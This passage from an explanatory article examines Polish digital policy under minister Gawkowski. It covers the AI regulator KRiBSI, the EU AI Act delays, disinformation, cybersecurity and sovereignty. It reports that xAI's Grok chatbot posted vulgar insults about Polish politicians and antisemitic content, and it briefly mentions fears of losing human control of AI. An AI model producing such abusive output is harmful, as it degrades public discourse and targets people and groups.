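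The law limits all state spending that results from the Act, with no separate budget for the sandbox. The limit is PLN 9.3 million in 2026 and PLN 23.7 million in 2027, rising to PLN 29.7 million in 2035. The ten-year total of about PLN 248 million also has to pay for inspections, opinions and salaries. If costs are likely to exceed a year's limit, KRiBSI's chair must cut them. EU funds can cover some of the equipment, but it is unclear how much of the PLN 64.3 million available for AI testing facilities is for the sandbox.

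Paula Skrzypecka, another technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita that she had never come across a project that took off thanks to a sandbox. She thought a sandbox could help developers of public-sector systems, who need to learn how officials work, but that developers of ordinary business products would learn more from customers. The ministry's target of 50 firms a year is therefore a better measure of the sandbox's activity than of its usefulness.

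### How independent is the regulator?

Under the first draft, the prime minister would have chosen the chair from a shortlist of up to three people. Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza warned that the shortlist could contain only one name, leaving no real choice. The final law gave the decision to parliament, but a similar problem arose.

In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), published on 10 September, Watchdog and 21 other organisations called on the speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates for KRiBSI chair and hold a public hearing. The next day, when Pamela Krzypkowska was still the only candidate, Łozińska reported that a hearing would take place on 15 September. Nominations were open until the day before the hearing, but apparently no one else was nominated.

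At the hearing, organisations asked Krzypkowska about KRiBSI's independence, support for business, and the safety of users and elections. Rzeczpospolita's *Kandydatka na szefową Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that she spoke for almost an hour and a half, mostly presenting KRiBSI as a body that would help companies use AI safely as well as enforce the rules. She said that innovation and safety were not a zero-sum game, and that a regulator cannot check AI systems properly without knowing how companies install them. She also called PLLuM and Bielik a national asset.

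The Sejm appointed Pamela Krzypkowska as the commission's first chair on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm powołał Pamelę Krzypkowską na szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). Far more MPs had supported the law itself. By the end of the month she was giving interviews as chair.

Krzypkowska studied at Warsaw University of Technology's mathematics and information science faculty and the University of Warsaw's philosophy faculty, and worked at Microsoft. As head of the ministry's research and innovation department, she was responsible for PLLuM and the two AI factories, and co-wrote the AI Policy to 2030. She clearly knows the subject, but she may have to judge systems and plans that she helped to create.

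The law protects her from political pressure. She has a fixed term, and parliament can remove her only for specific reasons, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a conflict of interest. She may not belong to a party or own shares in companies that KRiBSI supervises. Members of KRiBSI are independent in their work, and so are ministry employees when they act on its behalf. But the law does not require a break between working for the ministry and running the regulator.

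The arrangements for staff and money are weaker. In September 2025, Standerski described a bill that would give KRiBSI its own office. The final law instead gives it a unit inside the ministry, at the ministry's address. Its inspectors are ministry employees, and its money comes from the minister's part of the state budget. If the chair dies or parliament removes her, the minister decides which deputy takes over. Institutes supervised by the ministry can provide technical help with inspections. If someone complained about the legal assistant that NASK is building on PLLuM, ministry employees would investigate a ministry institute's product under a chair who used to run the PLLuM project. Members must withdraw from cases in which they are a party, but such a complaint would test whether KRiBSI is independent in practice.

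### The first months

The Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (KRiBSI) held its first meeting by the 11 November deadline. By 2 November its homepage also announced online services and recruitment for the Social Council, and the site had sections for complaints and requests for individual opinions. Some complaints had arrived before the formal procedure began, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pamela Krzypkowska, szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), an interview published on 30 September. There is no sign that KRiBSI had imposed a fine by early December, but it had held that power for only five weeks.

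The Social Council will have 9 to 15 unpaid members, whom KRiBSI chooses from candidates put forward by ombudsmen, business groups, trade unions, universities and NGOs. Its opinions, like GRAI's advice, are not binding, but KRiBSI must publish them. The council can also ask for proceedings against a company, and it is the body that asks the Sejm to remove KRiBSI's chair over a conflict of interest. It would be a stronger check on the chair if KRiBSI did not choose its members.

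Krzypkowska has said the first inspections will cover systems that assess employees' emotions, the labelling of deepfakes, undressing apps and tools that generate child sexual abuse images. Much of the content that platforms leave online falls under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which is also at issue in Gawkowski's dispute with X. In the September interview, she said that people who talk of AI agents taking control wrongly treat the agents as people, and that responsibility lies with those who build them. Her view fits the AI Act, which puts most duties on developers, but it does not settle how a regulator should inspect a system whose behaviour surprised its developers.

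Her list is a sensible start because it is mostly clear bans and labelling duties. The requirements for high-risk systems are harder to interpret, and the ministry wanted Brussels to give companies more time to meet them.

### The ministry's position in Brussels

Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws, from January to June 2025. It chose security as its theme and focused on cybersecurity in digital policy. Poland had little opportunity to change the AI Act during its presidency, because the Act was already law and the European Commission did not propose amending it until November. Poland was also poorly placed to press other countries on enforcement, since its own bill had not reached the cabinet.

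The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. As part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing them until supporting standards and guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Standerski argued in 2026 that nobody could require companies to comply fully with complicated duties when the Commission had not yet issued guidelines, Rzeczpospolita reported. His argument is strongest for small companies, which cannot afford to build a compliance system and then rebuild it when the guidelines appear. The ministry also had its own reason to welcome a delay, because in August 2026 Poland still had no working regulator to enforce the high-risk rules. It is less clear what Poland's negotiators asked for on individual deadlines.

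Digital rights groups opposed the postponement. Companies had known the main requirements since 2024, and the extension rewards only those that did not prepare on time. The people these systems assess also have to wait longer for protection. Krzypkowska herself pointed out in the September interview that today's AI can decide whether someone gets a job, with serious consequences if it is badly used. Missing guidelines are a good reason to postpone duties that depend on them, but a weaker reason to postpone basic requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight.

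The EU largely sided with those who wanted more time. It adopted the changes on 8 July 2026 in *Rozporządzenie Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady (UE) 2026/1744* (Parlament Europejski i Rada, 2026). It did not suspend the whole AI Act, and transparency duties began to apply in August. The bans on undressing apps and tools for creating child sexual abuse images followed on 2 December.

The extension also gives the ministry more time to legislate. Standerski told MPs in 2025 that Poland would need separate legislation to apply the high-risk rules. KRiBSI can use the time to hire staff and publish its first opinions, which would give Polish companies some of the guidance they lack even if the Commission is late again.

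## What does Gawkowski say about AI's dangers, sovereignty and competition?

When Gawkowski talks about the dangers of AI, he mostly means the people behind it: platform owners whose chatbots insult the public, Russian hackers, and companies that earn money from data they do not protect. He wants stricter rules for them and more technology under Polish control. He also says the EU should avoid overregulating.

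### Grok and the threat to block X

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on his platform X, posted vulgar insults about Polish politicians. According to Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025), it called Tusk "a red-headed son of a bitch" and "an EU puppet-master" over his support for recounting votes from the presidential election. Grok also produced antisemitic posts around the same time. The European Conservative's *EU Commission Wants To Have a Word with Musk Over ‘Antisemitic’ AI* put these down to a faulty update and a malfunction that lasted half a day. Gawkowski blamed Musk. According to heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*, he pointed out that Musk had wanted an AI that did not shy away from "politically incorrect" statements.

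The next morning he told the radio station RMF FM that algorithms were taking hate speech to a higher level. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he said, as quoted in Polskie Radio's *Poland to seek EU action against Musk over AI chatbot* (2025). He would not rule out blocking X if AI models on such platforms broke ethical principles and undermined technological sovereignty, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish deputy PM backs €650m digital boost and weighs blocking X* (2025).

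X's Polish users do have freedom of speech, and a block would take the whole platform from them along with the chatbot. Gawkowski used to worry about this kind of problem. In *Cyberkolonializm* (2018), published a year before he entered the Sejm, he criticised a law that let the financial supervisor KNF list suspicious websites, which internet providers then had to block automatically. He quoted the Panoptykon foundation's warning about mistakes and arbitrary decisions, and asked whether officials would soon be able to block a website or an article just because somebody disliked it. Even for child pornography and terrorist manuals, he wanted the law to define very precisely what had to be removed. By that standard, "ethical principles" are much too vague a reason to block a platform.

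On 9 July Gawkowski took the more conventional step of writing to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty. He asked her to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (Agence Europe, *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*). The letter cited systemic risks to fundamental rights (Tar, 2025, *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*). His ministry also hoped for a fine.

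The Commission moved slowly. It asked X for a "technical meeting", but The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025) reported on 17 July that the Commission was delaying an older investigation of X while it negotiated with Washington. In September it sent X questions that covered Grok's antisemitic posts. It fined X €120 million on 5 December, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data, IT-Online reported.

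The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, more than six months after Gawkowski's letter. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), cites manipulated sexual images, including possible child abuse material, but mentions neither the antisemitic posts nor the insults to politicians. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, which is close to the question Gawkowski had raised. He was therefore right that the DSA could apply to a chatbot, but the sexual images probably did more than Poland's complaint to bring about the case. Poland did not block X, and it is unclear whether the Commission has reached a decision.

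### Disinformation and the vetoed law

On 23 April 2026, at the European Economic Congress in Katowice, Gawkowski said that the state was "powerless" against platforms that spread false information. He compared them to "a bully in the classroom" and said they profit from disinformation and ignore complaints, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland's digital minister calls for new tools to tackle online disinformation* (2026). He wanted to force platforms to respond in real time. He partly blamed President Nawrocki, who in January had vetoed the bill applying the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in Poland.

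"Powerless" is an exaggeration, because the DSA applies directly in Poland and the Commission supervises the largest platforms itself, as the X cases show. The veto mainly affected the national part of the system, in which a coordinator in each country handles citizens' complaints. Even with the vetoed law, the state would have had limited means against disinformation, because the national procedures mostly deal with illegal content and many false statements are legal.

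Responding in real time would also be harder than Gawkowski suggested. He had written in *Cyberkolonializm* that a website must decide whether a comment breaks the law or is legitimate criticism before any court does. He gave the example of a portal that refused to delete a customer's complaint about a company and won in court. A platform that had only minutes to decide and risked a fine would probably have deleted the complaint.

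Gawkowski said in April that a new bill could reach the president by summer, but it is unclear what has happened to it since. President Nawrocki signed the Act on AI systems in July, so he does not reject every digital law from this ministry. Other speakers in Katowice described measures that need no presidential signature. Marek Błoński, head of the Polish Press Agency, announced a joint fact-checking service with the public broadcasters, and Warsaw's mayor, Rafał Trzaskowski, cited lessons in the city's schools on recognising AI-generated content.

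### Cyberattacks and encryption

Near the end of Poland's EU presidency in 2025, Gawkowski told PAP Biznes in the interview *EU begins to take cybersecurity seriously; ENISA should act operationally* that Russian attacks were the most dangerous threat to the country. He described attacks on critical infrastructure and disinformation meant to cause panic. He wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to spend less effort on regulation and more on helping countries prevent attacks and respond to them immediately. At home he was promoting a bill on the national cybersecurity system, which he said was finally supposed to stop data leaks.

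In 2026 another leak exposed data on as many as 19 million people, this time from MyDr, a private company that handled patients' records. Gawkowski said in September at the Economic Forum in Karpacz that three million people had blocked their national identity numbers within three days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Meta zapłaci oszukanym na Facebooku Polakom?* (2026). That was equivalent to less than a sixth of those affected. He opposed blocking everyone's number automatically because it could make daily life harder for older people.

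His ministry prepared another package of rules after the leak. Companies that process more than 100,000 records with identity numbers would need special security systems and audits, possibly from early 2027. Gawkowski admitted that some companies objected, but said he favoured pushing firms "to the wall" to make them invest in cybersecurity.

On 3 December 2026 the ministry announced a national plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Gawkowski said the plan set specific tasks for public offices and for organisations in the national cybersecurity system. The immediate concern that week was AI, because America's National Security Agency had warned that discoveries by leading AI companies seriously threatened the encryption of confidential information, though not immediately or everywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and four other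 companies urged businesses to upgrade their encryption, as WirtualneMedia.pl's *Giganci AI chcą lepszego szyfrowania. Minister ogłasza krajowy plan migracji danych* (2026) reported.

The ministry probably had most of the plan ready before these warnings, since a national migration takes long preparation. Encryption that resists quantum computers is not guaranteed to resist every attack that an AI model might discover, and the companies have not published the details. Still, the companies and the British and American agencies recommend replacing old encryption, and Poland now has a plan to do so, which the offices still have to carry out.

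### Loss of human control

Some AI researchers fear that people could lose control of very advanced systems. Gawkowski has written about this idea in the last main chapter of *Cyberkolonializm*, where six pages on AI in general are followed by a three-page section called "Machine revolts" and a shorter one called "Switching off the human". It is not clear from the titles alone how likely he thought such a revolt was.

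As minister he has mostly talked about more immediate dangers. His warning that ignoring Grok might "cost humanity" was about hate speech, and his answer was to hold its owner responsible. Tusk came closer to the subject of runaway AI in June 2026, when he said that governments must make sure people remain in control of new technologies and do not become their tools. But he may just as well have meant dependence on foreign companies, the main theme of his speech. It is unclear whether NASK's AI safety centre studies loss of control, or whether Poland signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration of November 2026.

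### What sovereignty means

In July 2025 Gawkowski said it was important to know who controls AI tools, and gave this as the reason for developing PLLuM and Bielik for public offices and for mObywatel, the government's app. The argument has some force, because an office can run an open Polish model on computers it controls, whereas the owner of a rented model can change or withdraw it. A single update had just changed Grok's behaviour.

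Tusk set a different standard in Sopot on 2 June 2026, when he said Poland should "at least have the ability to choose between competing entities", according to Polskie Radio's *Polish PM pledges technological sovereignty, AI investment* (2026). An office that can choose between two American cloud companies meets this standard, even if it controls neither. A choice of suppliers keeps prices down and makes it easier to leave a bad one, but it does not help much if both companies must obey the same foreign government.

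Tusk also announced a "sovereignty test" for government technology contracts worth more than PLN 5 million and infrastructure projects above PLN 15 million. Officials would ask whether a purchase creates a strategic dependency and whether Poland keeps control of its systems and data. Keeping control requires much more than having a choice. Existing bodies, including the cabinet's digitalisation committee, would oversee the test, and the government would publish the results every year. In the same speech, Tusk announced AI laboratories for about 12,000 schools, costing nearly PLN 2 billion. Deliveries of laptops and servers had already begun, before the test was in place.

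The cybersecurity bill that Gawkowski promoted in 2025 proposed letting the state designate suppliers as high-risk. Excluding them may make networks safer, but it also leaves buyers with fewer companies to choose from.

Supporters of Polish technology companies want more than either politician has promised. *Cyfrowa racja stanu*, a report by the economists' group Polska Sieć Ekonomii, accuses the state of making its own dependence worse. Związek Polska Chmura, an association of Polish cloud companies that would gain if the state bought more from Polish firms, commissioned the report. Rafał Pikuła presents the case in a sympathetic column for Spider's Web, *Wielka chmura, mały rozum. Jak polskie państwo robi autosabotaż* (2026). He writes that public bodies spent at least PLN 7 billion on IT systems in 2024, that much of it went to American and Asian companies, and that nobody in government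 tracks where the money ends up.

The column puts Poland's 2025 trade deficit in digital products at over PLN 60 billion. Tusk had given PLN 45 billion for the same year, up from PLN 9 billion in 2016. The two figures probably cover different products, but both are several times what public bodies spend on IT. Even if every public office bought only Polish systems, most of the deficit would remain, because private companies and consumers cause most of it. The complaint about missing records is stronger, because a government that does not know which suppliers it depends on cannot judge whether another contract would increase that dependence.

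Pikuła wrote that such reports had met with silence instead of causing an upheaval at the ministry. It is unclear whether the ministry has answered since. Tusk accepted the basic criticism with the test he announced a month before the column. That test applies to new purchases, while the critics also wanted a central audit of what the state already pays for.

In March 2025 Gawkowski also proposed taxing the revenue that large digital companies earn in Poland, including from targeted advertising and the sale of personal data. In August he said that work on the law was "ongoing" and that it could take effect by 2027, according to Agence Europe's *Poland still considering national tax on digital giants*. It is unclear how far the bill has progressed. Most companies of that size are American, so the tax would invite objections from Washington, and the Commission's caution over X in July 2025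 shows that trade talks can delay even the enforcement of existing law. Poland would be in a weaker position with its own tax than as part of an EU-wide one.

### Helping business and controlling it

On 9 July 2025, hours after the interview in which he refused to rule out blocking X, Gawkowski opened applications for the €650 million KPO package for digital technology. It offers loans of at least PLN 5 million, interest-free for local governments and universities. Companies can also apply, but few small ones need to borrow that much for software.

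He also told PAP Biznes that Poland was working with France and Germany to simplify digital law "so as not to over-regulate the European Union". In the same interview he said he wanted to use the DSA to limit Big Tech's influence. These aims are compatible if the strict rules apply to the largest platforms and the relief goes to smaller firms. The DSA roughly follows this split, since its heaviest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

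Other policies do not separate foreign giants from Polish companies as clearly. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for both foreign giants and Polish start-ups. A digital tax could raise advertising prices for Polish shops. The rules Gawkowski proposed after the MyDr leak would mostly burden Polish companies, and he openly chose control over lower costs.

Gawkowski does seem to follow one principle, which he stated in Karpacz: a company that earns money from data should invest in protecting it. This fits his wish to tax income from personal data and his proposal that fines paid by Meta should go to Poles cheated by fraudsters on Facebook. The principle is a reasonable basis for policy, but it limits help for businesses that depend on people's data, as much of AI does.

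### From *Cyberkolonializm* to the new book

Gawkowski's book *Niewidzialna rewolucja. Jak AI przejmuje świat* ("The Invisible Revolution: How AI Is Taking Over the World") came out on 12 November 2026. It covers AI's effects on work, the economy, cybersecurity and the state, as well as the growing role of algorithms in decisions. In a promotional video, he said readers would learn "how artificial intelligence seduces us", according to Super Express' *Krzysztof Gawkowski napisał książkę o AI*.

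The free extract soon drew criticism for its claim that AI "did not come from the deliberations of scientists". The claim opens a chapter on the "eternal dream of creation", in which Gawkowski argues that people had long wanted to create a better, more lasting and perhaps even immortal version of themselves, which made AI less a technological project than a "spiritual" one. Spider's Web's *Wicepremier napisał książkę o AI* (2026) objected that AI grew directly out of mathematics, logic and research, including the work of the Polish logicians Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski.

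The objection is correct. Gawkowski could have written that the dream is older than the science, which is true and would have served his argument as well. He also contradicts himself by saying that people could not even have guessed at such a thing and then that the idea had been with them for a long time. The mistake is odd for a minister who promotes Polish AI, because Polish logicians are among the country's best claims to a part in AI's history.

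Some readers also accused him of having AI write the book. Christopher Keruac, a programmer, wrote on X that everyone was discussing whether AI had written the introduction. Nobody seems to have produced evidence, and clumsy or generic prose does not prove that AI wrote it. Brandsit's *Mamy nowego ministra cyfryzacji. Kim jest Krzysztof Gawkowski?* noted that Gawkowski had already published *Cyberkolonializm* and several crime novels before he became minister. He does not appear to have replied publicly to either criticism.

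The older book reveals more about how his views have changed. Its chapter on internet law warns mainly about the state. Gawkowski complained that police and other services had requested Poles' phone and location data over 1.1 million times in 2016 and more than 1.5 million in 2017, with almost no outside control, and that governments of every party took this for granted. He urged readers to sign petitions and join protests. As minister he talks much more about companies and Russia, and his ministry's Act on AI systems leaves the intelligence services outside KRiBSI's authority.
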